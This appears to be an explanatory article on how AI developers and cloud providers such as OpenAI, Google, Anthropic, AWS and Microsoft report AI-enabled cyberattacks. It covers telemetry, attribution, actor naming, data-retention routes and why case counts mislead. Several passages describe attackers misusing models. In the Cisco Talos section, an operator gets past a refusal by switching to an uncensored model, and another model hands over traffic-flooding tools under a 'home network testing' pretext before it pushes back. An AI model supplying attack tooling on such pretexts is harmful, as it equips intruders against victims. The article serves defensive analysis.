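# How AI developers and cloud providers report AI-enabled cyber operations, and why their reports differ

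## What these reports are and who publishes them

Companies that build AI models, and companies that rent out the computers those models run on, publish reports on people who use AI for hacking. These are threat intelligence reports, an older genre, on a newer subject. A threat intelligence report is a published account of who attacked whom, by what methods and on what evidence, written so that others can act on it. An AI-enabled cyber operation is an intrusion, theft or extortion campaign in which the attacker used an AI model for at least one step. This definition is broad enough to include both a criminal who asks a chatbot to repair a broken script as part of a break-in and a crew whose AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) find a weakness and break in unattended.

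A case from November 2026 lies near the unattended end. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes it, and the trade journalist Otto (2026) summarizes the main findings in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Russian-speaking hackers ran a system that Google named "exploit_agent". It monitored widely used software for security fixes, worked out which flaw each fix closed, then wrote and launched an attack on that flaw. Google's analysts believe this was the first attack that AI ran from end to end. Data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not name a group or state.

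A security team at a French newspaper, for example, wants to know what signs of an attack to look for. Google's analysts found that tools of this kind sacrifice stealth for speed and leave easily noticed traces, which could help the team detect an attack if someone describes them.

A victim first wants to know that it was attacked, and a particular newspaper can't tell from the phrase "French websites in the media sector" whether it was among the targets. It also wants to know what the intruders took and whether they can come back, since the investigators also found scripts for planting webshells, small programs on a web server that let an intruder run commands there later. A private call would answer these questions better than a public report.

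The system combined frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, with models on machines that the attackers controlled. Rival AI companies therefore have a different worry, which is whether one of their own commercial models did part of the work. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that when attackers use several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they use any one of them, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). A rival's report may cover the part of a case that a developer can't see. The report Nimmo was presenting, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) stated that threat activity seldom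 stays on one platform and does not always stay with one model.

A government wants to know who carried out the attack and how serious the threat is. Diplomats and intelligence agencies would handle an attack by a Russian intelligence service, while police would handle one by a Russian-speaking criminal in a third country. The evidence in this case was Russian-language comments in the code, which either could have written.

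### The working vocabulary

The reports are based on telemetry, the records that a company's systems produce, such as prompts, account data, network traffic or events on a computer. Prompts can reveal important details of an attacker's operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group, asked Gemini, Google's model, for help with a script. The script gave Google the domain of the group's control server and an encryption key.

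That domain is an indicator of compromise, a trace of an attack that defenders can search for. Other examples are a network address and a file fingerprint, which is a short code computed from a file's contents. Indicators are precise, but they go out of date. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and rebuild the malware if so. A fingerprint of the old file won't match the rebuilt one.

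A technique is a way of carrying out one step of an attack. It lasts longer because it is described generally enough that a defender can still recognise it when the tools change. The same group relied on device code phishing, which abuses the legitimate sign-in process of a cloud email service, and the technique stays the same when the group registers a new domain. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK that gives each technique an identifier, so that two companies can be sure they mean the same thing. Planting a webshell, for instance, is T1505.003.

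Attribution is the judgement of who was behind an operation, with a stated degree of confidence. OpenAI (2025) banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose operators used Chinese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor sector, among others. The email address behind at least one account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. OpenAI concluded that the operators showed hallmarks "consistent with" work for Chinese intelligence, which is a weaker claim than saying that Chinese intelligence employed them.

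Each company assigns its own names to threat actors, the people or groups behind operations, so anyone who counts names across reports will count some groups twice. TEMP.Zagros is also called Muddy Water, and the Russian group APT28 is also called FROZENLAKE. Malware can have several names too, such as the program that Google calls PROMPTSTEAL and CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, calls LAMEHUG. Anthropic numbers its actors as "Generative Threat Groups", so the Russian espionage group above is GTG-20006. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links this actor to Midnight Blizzard.

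Threat intelligence is all this information put together for a reader who has to make a decision. CyberInsider highlighted an example from Google's tracker for the third quarter of 2026, in which one financially motivated actor used a framework of several agents to build and launch a large credential theft operation in less than six hours. A company that checks its security alerts once a day can learn from this example that it needs to check them more often.

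Reports on AI-enabled operations add the term "uplift", which means how much more an attacker achieved with AI than the same attacker would have achieved without it. Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. In one of its September 2026 cases, a hacktivist with stolen API keys (the credentials that give a program access to a model) kept up a campaign against several victims. Anthropic judged that a year earlier, this would have required many skilled operators. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same attacker working without AI.

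### Three roles, unevenly held

What a company can report depends on its business. An AI developer trains models and offers them to users. A cloud provider rents out computing and often hosts models, whether its own or other developers'. A security company sells protection against attacks and investigates them on the victim's side.

A single attacker's activity can involve more than one of these publishers. Anthropic's September report describes a French-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic suspects of being an affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters. He or she used Claude and also ran ten servers on Amazon's cloud that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys left in the code. The group GTG-20006 hijacked hotels' guest Wi-Fi to deliver malware. Microsoft Threat Intelligence published a report on that method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic described what the group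 did with Claude.

Information also passes between roles through published reports. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) covers Korean-language accounts that sought help with malware. Indicators from those accounts overlapped with a report by the security company Trellix, which had tied similar activity to phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions.

Google holds all three roles. It develops Gemini. It runs Google Cloud, which has its own publication on attacks in cloud environments, Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*. And it owns Mandiant, whose investigators respond to break-ins. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group listed its sources as Mandiant's engagements, Gemini and its own research, and one finding in that issue shows what the combination buys. Google's analysts came across an attack on a previously unknown software flaw and concluded with high confidence,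 from the style of the code, that the criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw. They did not believe that the model was Gemini. A developer that looked only at the use of its own model would have had nothing to find. (Google also sells threat intelligence, and the page invites the reader to book a demo. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but the report is partly a shop window.)

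Anthropic's only role is as an AI developer. The same is mostly true of OpenAI, though its *Security* news page for August and September 2026 has several posts about Daybreak, an offering for defenders that moves the company some way towards the security business.

Microsoft can also claim all three roles. It runs the Azure cloud, is a large security company, and trains some models of its own. The July report on hotel Wi-Fi came from its security business. Amazon is mainly a cloud provider. It also trains the Nova models, and its security products mostly protect its own cloud customers.

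### The series since 2024

OpenAI was the first AI research lab to publish reports on the abuse it had disrupted, according to Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. They wrote in February 2025 that a year had passed since it began, which puts the first report in February 2024. A second report followed in May 2024. In October 2024, OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reported more than 20 operations and deceptive networks disrupted since January. OpenAI then published collections of cases in February, June and October 2025 and in February 2026, roughly one every four months. OpenAI counted ten cases in the June 2025 collection.

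Then the format changed. From the summer of 2026 OpenAI put out shorter pieces on one or two cases each:

- 10 June: two clusters of accounts, probably Chinese, that tried to sway American debates about technology, in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*.
- Early August: a scam centre in Cambodia, which TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covered.
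- 25 August: a self-described expert community with hidden Russian operators, in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).
- 30 September: an attempt to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which can help others to copy the model, in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.
- 8 October: Russian and Iranian propaganda, as Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported.

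OpenAI publishes most often, but none of the five is mainly about a computer intrusion, so a reader interested in hacking would have learned little from them.

Google published its first report on the misuse of Gemini, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, in January 2025. The second, published on 5 November 2025, introduced the name AI Threat Tracker. The series has been close to quarterly since then. Google published issues in February 2026 and on 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group published one on 8 September, and the issue with exploit_agent appeared on 16 November. The tracker covers other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini.

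Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025. The November report covered a campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. The next report in the series, released on 10 September 2026, is more than 140 pages long and covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A little over a quarter of it is about hacking, and the rest covers six other kinds of harm, including surveillance and biological misuse.

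| Period | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | February, May, October | none | none |
| January to June 2025 | February, June | January | March |
| July to December 2025 | October | November | August, November |
| January to June 2026 | February, June | February, May | none |
| July to November 2026 | August (two), September, October | September, November | September |

On Anthropic's publishing schedule, the public could wait nine months to read about an operation that the company stopped in December 2025, rather than the few months it would have taken on Google's. Anthropic did pass intelligence to authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate, so the people best placed to act may have heard much sooner, though outsiders mostly can't check whether they did.

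### No common standard

These reports follow no common standard. Each company decides what counts as a case, what period to cover, what to call the attacker, how to express confidence and how much technical detail to publish. ATT&CK provides a shared vocabulary for techniques, but companies do not have to use it.

Threat intelligence reports differ from two related practices. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority of an event, usually under a legal duty and with a deadline. Information sharing is a voluntary exchange of findings among companies, or between companies and governments, mostly in private. A threat intelligence report is also voluntary, but anyone can read it, including the attacker. Companies have also begun to publish accounts of incidents in which their own AI agents did the hacking, such as OpenAI's August 2026 post about one of its agents breaking into Hugging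 Face, a platform for sharing models. Those accounts are a different kind of document because no outside attacker was using the model.

The companies' numbers can't be added together because there is no reporting standard. OpenAI's total of more than 20 for 2024 includes both hacking and propaganda. Anthropic states that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so their number doesn't show how common such operations are. A company may report no case of some kind because there was none, because it couldn't detect it, or because it chose not to disclose it.

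The differences build up over five steps, and companies do not always take them in the same order:

1. Observe: a company notices something in its telemetry.
2. Analyse: its investigators work out what happened, who was probably behind it and how much the AI contributed.
3. Notify: it tells victims, other companies or authorities, or decides not to.
4. Publish: it chooses which cases and which details to make public.
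5. Use: security teams, rival companies and governments act on the result, with only as much to go on as the earlier steps left in.

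## What each company can see, and which cases it selects

A company can only report what its own records show, and different companies keep different records. Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), a white paper that the French non-profit published in July after consulting AI developers and security companies, divides these companies into three groups. Model developers see attackers' prompts, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and can see the timing of requests from an automated system. They seldom see whether any of it worked on a victim. The other two groups are security companies, which don't see the prompts. Network security companies watch traffic, so they can spot an intruder's control server or an intruder moving from one machine to the next. Endpoint security companies watch programs and files on individual devices, so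 they have the most direct view of the damage.

Suppose an attacker asks a chatbot for a script that copies passwords out of a browser, then runs it on an accountant's laptop. The developer has the request, but probably nothing that identifies the laptop. The endpoint company has the script, but can't tell from watching it run whether a person or a model wrote it. The network company sees data going to an unfamiliar server. Linking these records requires a detail that appears in more than one of them, such as the server domain that TEMP.Zagros revealed to Gemini. Without such a detail, only the developer has evidence that AI was involved, and the other companies treat the case as an ordinary theft.

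According to the Paris Peace Forum, sharing more data would only partly fix this. The records come in different formats, on different time scales and under different legal rules, and the industry has no agreed standard for marking an incident as AI-related. The people closest to an intrusion also have little reason to look for AI. While files are being stolen, stopping the theft matters more to a defender than finding out whether a person or AI wrote the malware. An incident report that doesn't mention AI is therefore weak evidence that the attacker worked without it.

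### When one company's model runs on another's cloud

Cloud providers can hold several kinds of record at once. They know who rents a machine and who pays for it, and if they host a model, they may also hold the prompts. A business or an attacker can buy access to Claude from Anthropic, or through Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or Google's Vertex AI, the three big clouds' services for hosted models. The terms of the service they use determine which company could notice an attacker.

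On Bedrock, Amazon Web Services (AWS) does the monitoring. It runs the models in accounts that their developers can't enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. How much it keeps depends on the model. AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS stores no prompts for Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, it keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review them. For most of OpenAI's models, AWS keeps only the traffic that an automatic classifier flags, for up to 30 days, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS doesn't pass any of this content to the developer.

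When AWS suspects abuse, it may write to the email address on the customer's account and ask for an explanation. It can suspend access to one model or to the whole of Bedrock if the customer breaks the terms or doesn't answer. (If the abuser is a thief using the customer's credentials, this email may be the first the customer hears of it, assuming that someone reads that mailbox.)

The data-sharing rules for the Fable models have changed since the first one came out. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026 customers had to agree to send their prompts to Anthropic for 30 days' storage and human review. AWS now calls that setting legacy and says it does not share content with model developers. Anthropic still requires human review for these models, but on Bedrock the reviewers work for Amazon.

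Storage matters because some attacks don't show up in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record will miss them. Every hacking case in Anthropic's September report involved the Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. If one of those attackers had used Opus 4.8 through Bedrock, AWS's automatic checks might have caught individual requests, but neither company would have had stored prompts to reconstruct the campaign from.

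Microsoft's arrangements vary by model. For the models it sells directly, which include OpenAI's, Microsoft screens prompts as they arrive and looks for patterns of abuse, with its own staff involved. Its Azure OpenAI terms allow it to suspend or end a customer's access for recurring or severe abuse. Customers with very sensitive data can apply to opt out of storage and human review, but Microsoft warns that its detection may then be less accurate. When Microsoft directly sells other developers' models, it processes the prompts itself and does not share them.

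Claude on Azure works the other way round. The model runs in Azure, but Anthropic operates it and is the data processor, as Microsoft explained when it made the service generally available. Automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic's Trust and Safety team, according to InfoQ (2026), so some customer data can leave Azure. Microsoft manages identity and billing, as Meyer (2026) pointed out in *Clarification Need*, a post on Microsoft's support forum about what Anthropic retains. A thorough ban therefore needs information from both companies, because Anthropic can read the suspicious prompts and Microsoft knows whose account they came from.

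Google's service resembles Amazon's in that the prompts Anthropic requires Google to keep for 30 days stay in Google Cloud, according to Anthropic. *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* (Sondre, April 2026) quotes Anthropic's assurance that it receives no conversation data from Vertex AI or Bedrock. At the time, that assurance did not cover Microsoft's service. Anthropic refers customers to Google for details of retention on Google Cloud. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify whether Google's staff or an automatic system examines a flagged conversation there.

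| Route to the model | Who can store prompts | Who can review them | Who controls the customer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 to 5.2 on Bedrock | AWS, up to 30 days | AWS staff | AWS |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | nobody | automatic checks only | AWS |
| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS, flagged traffic only | automatic checks | AWS |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft, unless the customer opts out | Microsoft staff | Microsoft |
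| Claude on Azure | Anthropic | Anthropic, for flagged content | Microsoft |
| Claude Fable models on Google Cloud | Google, 30 days | unclear from Anthropic's policy | Google |

If an AWS reviewer finds a spy using Fable 5.2 on Bedrock, AWS can cut off the account. Its terms bar it from giving the prompts to Anthropic, and they don't cover whether AWS would tell Anthropic that it had caught someone. If it doesn't, Anthropic can't look for the same group among its direct customers, and the case won't appear in Anthropic's next report. It is also unclear which company should warn the spy's victims, since each could reasonably expect the other to do so. Anthropic stated in September that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. This is reassuring about the traffic Anthropic can examine, but less so about traffic that only a cloud provider can examine.

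Developers also can't see everything that happens on their own platforms, because both Anthropic and OpenAI let some business customers use models with zero data retention. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw this from a particular customer. If it does, it stores that customer's content in encrypted logs, which its staff still may not read unless the law requires it.

### A rented fleet and a stolen key

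GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several clusters of criminals, all suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters. One of them is the French-speaking operator whose ten rented Amazon machines searched Android apps for passwords. The machines checked what they found and sent the working credentials, sorted into more than 100 types, to a Telegram group. A second program collected access tokens for GitHub, the site where companies store their code. Anthropic traced most of the confirmed breaches linked to this operator to these credentials and tokens.

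The group also took victims' AI keys during several break-ins. It used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In that time it compromised a French retail chain, probed an online identity company, and continued its attack on a non-profit it had already breached. The French-speaking operator also kept working on a shop for stolen payment cards.

Each company involved could see part of this. Amazon could see a customer using ten machines to download apps in bulk, which security researchers also do. Anthropic could see the prompts, but for those three weeks they arrived under a legitimate customer's name. The retail chain could see an intrusion. The owner of the key could see unexplained usage on its account, if anyone there was checking. Few companies would probably have been checking. Gérôme Billois of the consultancy Wavestone, in a statement that the Paris Peace Forum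 printed, says most of the large enterprises Wavestone advises have little or no monitoring of how AI systems are used in their own environments.

The operators left a server address and several passwords exposed, and one of them uploaded something to a public website from inside a victim's systems. These mistakes made the investigation easier, because they gave investigators details to match against another company's records. Investigators would have less to report, or nothing, about a more careful group using the same tools.

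Anthropic's account also shows the limits of what a developer can verify. Anthropic states as fact that the criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. In the case of an energy company, it reports only that the operators claimed they could control the electric-car chargers in the homes of the company's customers. A model developer can read an attacker's claim in a prompt, but checking it usually requires access to the victim's systems.

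Stolen keys also make the simplest statistic, the number of accounts a company has banned, less reliable. The count misses an attacker who never opened an account, and if the developer suspends the keys' owners, it includes victims. Anthropic lists "cover" among the things a thief gains, because the activity looks like the key owner's. The hacktivist in the same report ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, using software that switched among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

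### AI services switched on in a victim's cloud

The ShinyHunters affiliates used AI access that their victims already had, while an attacker in Google's September 2026 report set up new access in the victim's cloud environment. The attacker got in with a GitHub access token that had been left exposed, in April according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the attacker then enabled the cloud's enterprise AI services, installed tools for managing access to models, started new machines, and requested a higher quota of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models.

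A model developer would have had trouble noticing this, because it would have seen an established organisation starting to use AI, with no stolen key and no suspicious new account. The cloud provider was much better placed, because enabling a service, starting a machine and requesting a quota all leave entries in the account's records. The quota request is especially useful because the attacker has to ask the provider for it, but honest companies make the same request when they begin an AI project. The provider can see that the pattern is unusual, but only the customer can confirm that nobody there ordered the activity.

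Customers have a financial reason to check for hijacked AI access. It has left victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). But a bill shows only that someone stole computing power. Without the prompts, an investigator can't tell whether the thief was reselling access, writing malware or running an ordinary chatbot.

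In the credential theft that took less than six hours, described in the same Google report, the attacker also worked from inside a victim's cloud, so the scans came from the victim's own internet addresses, as CyberInsider noted. The attacker collected thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. A security company protecting one of those third parties would have traced the attack to an innocent organisation. Google could trace it further because Mandiant investigated the break-in at that organisation.

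### Open-weight models and resold access

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, in which case the developer receives no prompts. According to the Paris Peace Forum, developers can see almost nothing of how these models are used once they release the weights.

UNC6508, a suspected Chinese espionage group, apparently ran an open-weight model inside victims' cloud environments that it had already breached, according to Google's analysts (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*). This would have given the group free computing power, with no AI company reading its prompts. Detection would then have depended mainly on the victims' own cloud security. Ticong advises research institutions to trace any sudden use of graphics processors to a known project and owner. The advice is sensible, but universities and medical research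 centres already use a lot of computing, and the same group had stayed inside some research networks unnoticed for more than a year.

Developers have a less clear view of who is using their models when access is resold. Resellers collect many accounts or stolen keys and sell access to them. The developer still receives the prompts, but many people may share an account, and any of them may also spread their requests over other accounts. The Paris Peace Forum calls this "partial visibility". An investigator can read each conversation and still not know where a campaign begins and ends, or how many people are behind it.

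Buyers may not know what they are using either. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, that sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole customers' Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers. If police seized a customer's computer, the customer might sincerely but mistakenly tell them that Claude had done the work.

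If the Forum is right that malicious activity is moving towards open-weight models, developers' reports will cover a shrinking share of it. A developer that improves its safeguards might speed up this move, and its case numbers could then fall while the number of attacks stays the same.

### Evidence from the attackers' own files

Some of what the developers can't see is recorded on the attackers' machines. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save logs of prompts on the computer where they run. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, collected a large set of these logs and related files that attackers had left where others could find them. Unlike a single developer's records, these files can cover every model an attacker used.

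A Spanish-speaking operator in the collection had built an AI agent to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram, many of which handle cryptocurrency. The model refused, and its developer could have seen only that refusal and counted it as a success for the safeguards. But the files that Cisco Talos recovered show that the operator switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. In at least one case, the agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

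Files can also show the order in which things happened. Another person in the collection, who apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, asked a model for tools to flood websites with traffic, saying they were for testing a home network. The model provided the basic tools and began to push back only after the prompts made the real purpose hard to miss. A developer that reported this as a refusal would be describing the end of the conversation accurately but leaving out the tools the model had already provided.

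Even so, the files are incomplete. Cisco Talos couldn't recover some text files that the television operator had given the model. For a French-speaking thief of cloud credentials, it had no conversations, only the thief's standing instructions to the AI and the resulting tools and output. From those it established that the thief had collected data from 54 targets. In another case, the logs contain drafts of a manipulative email campaign but don't show that anyone sent the emails.

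The case of a Turkish-speaking operator is harder to classify. The operator broke into poorly protected file-sharing programs and used the computers running them to mine cryptocurrency, with up to 582 machines connected at once. The operator used AI throughout the servers for repairs and administration, but none of the conversations that Cisco Talos recovered link AI to creating or running the mining tools. Nobody has the conversations that would settle whether this was an AI-enabled cyber operation, so one company could reasonably include it in its total and another could leave it out.

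The collection is also skewed because Cisco Talos depended on attackers' mistakes, and a disciplined intelligence service is less likely to leave its prompt logs exposed. Some people in the sample may not be criminals. Several claimed to be testing systems with permission, and the researchers often couldn't tell whether this was true. The researchers found that safeguards "did not provide much protection", but the sample probably makes safeguards look weaker than they are, because an attacker who gave up after the first refusal would leave few files worth collecting. Developers' reports probably make safeguards look stronger than they are, because they mostly describe people the developer caught and banned.

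Decoys provide another kind of evidence. Pillar Security set up servers that looked like exposed AI systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day, Techzine reported. Because the researchers control what they count, they could run the same decoys next year and make a meaningful comparison. But the figure covers attacks on AI systems and doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI themselves.

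### Why more published cases need not mean more attacks

A company finds only some of the cases that occur and then chooses which of those to publish. It usually chooses the striking ones, as Anthropic did in September. Part of Google's report is filtered further because it comes from Mandiant's investigations, and many victims never bring in outside investigators.

Some invented numbers show how much this can hide. Say a developer has 10 million users, and one in 100,000 uses its model in a hacking operation. That makes 100 operations. The developer's investigators find 20% of them and publish half of what they find, so the report has ten cases. The next year's report has 20. Any one of the first four changes in this table would explain it:

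| What changed | Operations on the platform | Found | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| More investigators, who find 40% | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Twice as many users | 200 | 40 | 20 |
| Users twice as likely to attack | 200 | 40 | 20 |
| The company publishes every case it finds | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Attacks double, but half use open-weight models | 100, plus 100 elsewhere | 20 | 10 |

The developer's users have become more dangerous only in the third row. In the second row, the risk per user is the same, but victims are still worse off because there are twice as many attacks. In the first and fourth rows, nothing has changed outside the company. The last row is perhaps the most worrying, because attacks have doubled but the report is the same length as the previous year's.

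To tell these apart, a reader needs to know how many users the company had, how much traffic it could examine, how many investigators it employed, and how many cases it found but left out. The case reports don't give all these figures together, and the number of users is a poor guide to the number of people because of stolen keys and resellers.

The Paris Peace Forum cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks more than 250 threat actors, showing an 89% rise in AI-enabled operations in 2025. Attackers very likely did use AI more, but there is no standard for what makes an operation AI-enabled, so some of the rise could come from analysts who had learned to recognise the signs or started to look for them.

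Publishing only the most novel cases can also create the appearance of a trend. Anthropic found that AI carried out or coordinated the attack directly in most of the operations in its September report. Two months earlier, the Paris Peace Forum had written that attackers mostly used AI as an assistant, or as an agent with limited independence. Attackers may have changed their methods over the summer, but both statements could also be true at the same time. Suppose AI largely runs one operation in ten. A company that finds 20 operations and publishes the ten most novel will include two of this kind in its report. If it finds 100 the following year and again publishes ten, all ten can be of this kind, even though their share of all operations is still one in ten.

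## Establishing who did it and how much AI contributed

An investigation at an AI developer often starts with a single suspicious account. The analyst looks for other accounts run by the same people, compares this cluster with attackers that other companies have described, and decides how confident to be about a match. To judge the AI's part, the analyst reads the conversations and works out what the model did at each stage of the attack. The last step is to find out whether the attack worked. An analyst can get one step right and another wrong, so a report may describe the AI's role accurately but blame the wrong country.

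### Linking accounts to a group

The Korean-language accounts that OpenAI banned in 2025 show how an analyst builds a cluster. Many were active in the same narrow windows, and each kept to one kind of work, such as converting browser extensions or setting up a private network server. This pattern suggests a team that has divided up its tasks, but that team could also be a small software company. OpenAI acknowledged that many of the requests could have had legitimate uses. The overlap with Trellix's report on phishing made an innocent explanation less likely.

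The language, themes and working hours all fit what security researchers believe about North Korean groups, but OpenAI didn't name a country and wrote that it was "not able to independently make an attribution". South Koreans also speak Korean and keep similar hours. If OpenAI had named North Korea, readers would probably have taken that as independent confirmation of a conclusion that rested largely on other people's evidence.

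When groups share tools, analysts can mistake them for a single group. Several groups have used Winnti, a program for controlling other people's computers, since 2010, but analysts at first attributed all of this activity to one "Winnti Group". *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025), a study of how security companies name attackers, describes this case.

AI could make this mistake more common. Anthropic concluded from the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates' approaches and objectives that they belonged to one operation, although each seemed to have its own tools. Yet Anthropic found that criminals, a hacktivist and Russian spies all worked in similar ways, and some attackers used public attack frameworks. Similar methods are weaker evidence of a connection when so many attackers share them. Anthropic also warns that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates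 who is behind it.

The security company Proofpoint had to decide whether TA415, an established Chinese state-sponsored group, was behind fake job applications sent to Taiwanese chip companies. Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips*, published in July 2025, explains how its analysts decided. The attackers used a backdoor that Proofpoint had previously seen only from TA415, and like TA415 they sent their emails from compromised Taiwanese university accounts. But they loaded some of their malware in a simpler way and didn't hide their control server as TA415 usually does. Because of these differences, and because Chinese espionage groups often share tools, Proofpoint tracked the attackers separately as UNK_FistBump. The prefix "UNK_" marks a cluster that Proofpoint hasn't watched for long enough to give a permanent number.

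Analysts can sometimes trace an operation to individual people. Anthropic identified two operators of a Chinese-speaking espionage group, GTG-10007, as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. These details don't show who, if anyone, directed the students. The group used AI to scout foreign governments, but its hands-on break-ins all targeted victims inside China, which would be unexpected for a group that only spies abroad for the Chinese state.

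### One case, three companies

In October 2025, OpenAI tied the Chinese-language accounts it had banned for phishing and malware work to two labels used by security companies, Proofpoint's UNK_DropPitch and Volexity's UTA0388. One link was a shared email address. Another was that some of the programs the operators worked on in ChatGPT resembled malware that Proofpoint calls HealthKick and Volexity calls GOVERSHELL. Volexity considers HealthKick the first of five variants of the same malware, according to The Hacker News (2025). The targets also matched. OpenAI noted an interest in American universities and think tanks, and Proofpoint had linked UNK_DropPitch to campaigns against such organisations in June.

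The cross-references are useful because each company had evidence that the others lacked. OpenAI saw the operators ask for polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, then adjust the tone and add references to particular institutions. It also saw them research how to automate mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, but couldn't confirm that they went ahead. Volexity examined the emails that arrived. Many came from invented people and some made little sense, so Volexity judged with "medium confidence" that automation, "LLM or otherwise", had written and sent some of them with little or no human oversight. Proofpoint saw the operators' commands on victims' computers, which included typing mistakes that suggested a person had typed them.

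Together, these observations suggest that people did the break-ins by hand and may have automated some of the phishing. OpenAI's evidence alone would have shown a plan but not its result, and Volexity's would have shown the result but not which tools the attackers had considered. A defender who reads OpenAI's account can also look up the other two labels to find malware descriptions and indicators to search for.

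The three reports are still not three independent confirmations. The evidence that ChatGPT was used came from OpenAI. OpenAI also compared the code with descriptions the security companies had already published. If those companies had wrongly merged two groups, OpenAI's comparison could have repeated the error.

### Why one group has several names

One company may know a group from its malware and another from its control servers, so at first neither can be sure that both are tracking the same people. Groups also split, merge and borrow tools. Analysts sometimes give a temporary name to a cluster of activity and publish that name before they learn that the cluster belongs to a known group.

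Roa and colleagues measured the result. They collected 3,287 names from 15 sources that draw on 13,371 reports, corrected misspellings and other variations, and linked any two names that a published list treated as aliases. This left 977 clusters, each presumably one attacker:

- 62% of the clusters contained a single name.
- 90% contained four names or fewer.
- 2% contained 15 or more.

So most attackers have only one name, or a few, and the confusion is concentrated in a few heavily studied groups. Groups had more aliases when more reports covered them and more companies reported on them. The largest cluster had 520 names, all historically associated with China's military, but Roa and colleagues caution that some clusters are too big. If one list matches A with B and another matches B with C, the program groups all three, so a single wrong alias can merge two large groups.

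Microsoft calls one well-studied Russian group Midnight Blizzard. Other companies call it Cozy Bear, APT29 or UNC2452, according to Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming*. Google's two threat intelligence teams used APT29 and ICECAP until July 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) replaced both with ICE RELIC. Anthropic's GTG-20006 is probably another name for the same group. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and attackers maintained by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists 37 GTG names under Anthropic's September report alone, including those for propagandists and other non-hackers.

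Microsoft and CrowdStrike have tried to fix this by having their analysts compare notes directly, and have matched their names for more than 80 groups. This should be more reliable than an outsider's guess from two blog posts, because the analysts can discuss evidence that neither company publishes. They aren't aiming for one set of names. CrowdStrike says a universal standard "is not practical", and Roa and colleagues reach a similar view, since companies would first have to share sensitive customer records. Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* objects that the public still has no shared naming system independent of the companies that sell security products. A translation table helps defenders see which names refer to the same group, but those companies still decide which groups are the same.

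### What the companies say about their confidence

| Company and case | Evidence | Wording of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Chinese-language accounts | email address, language, targets, similar code | hallmarks "consistent with" work for Chinese intelligence |
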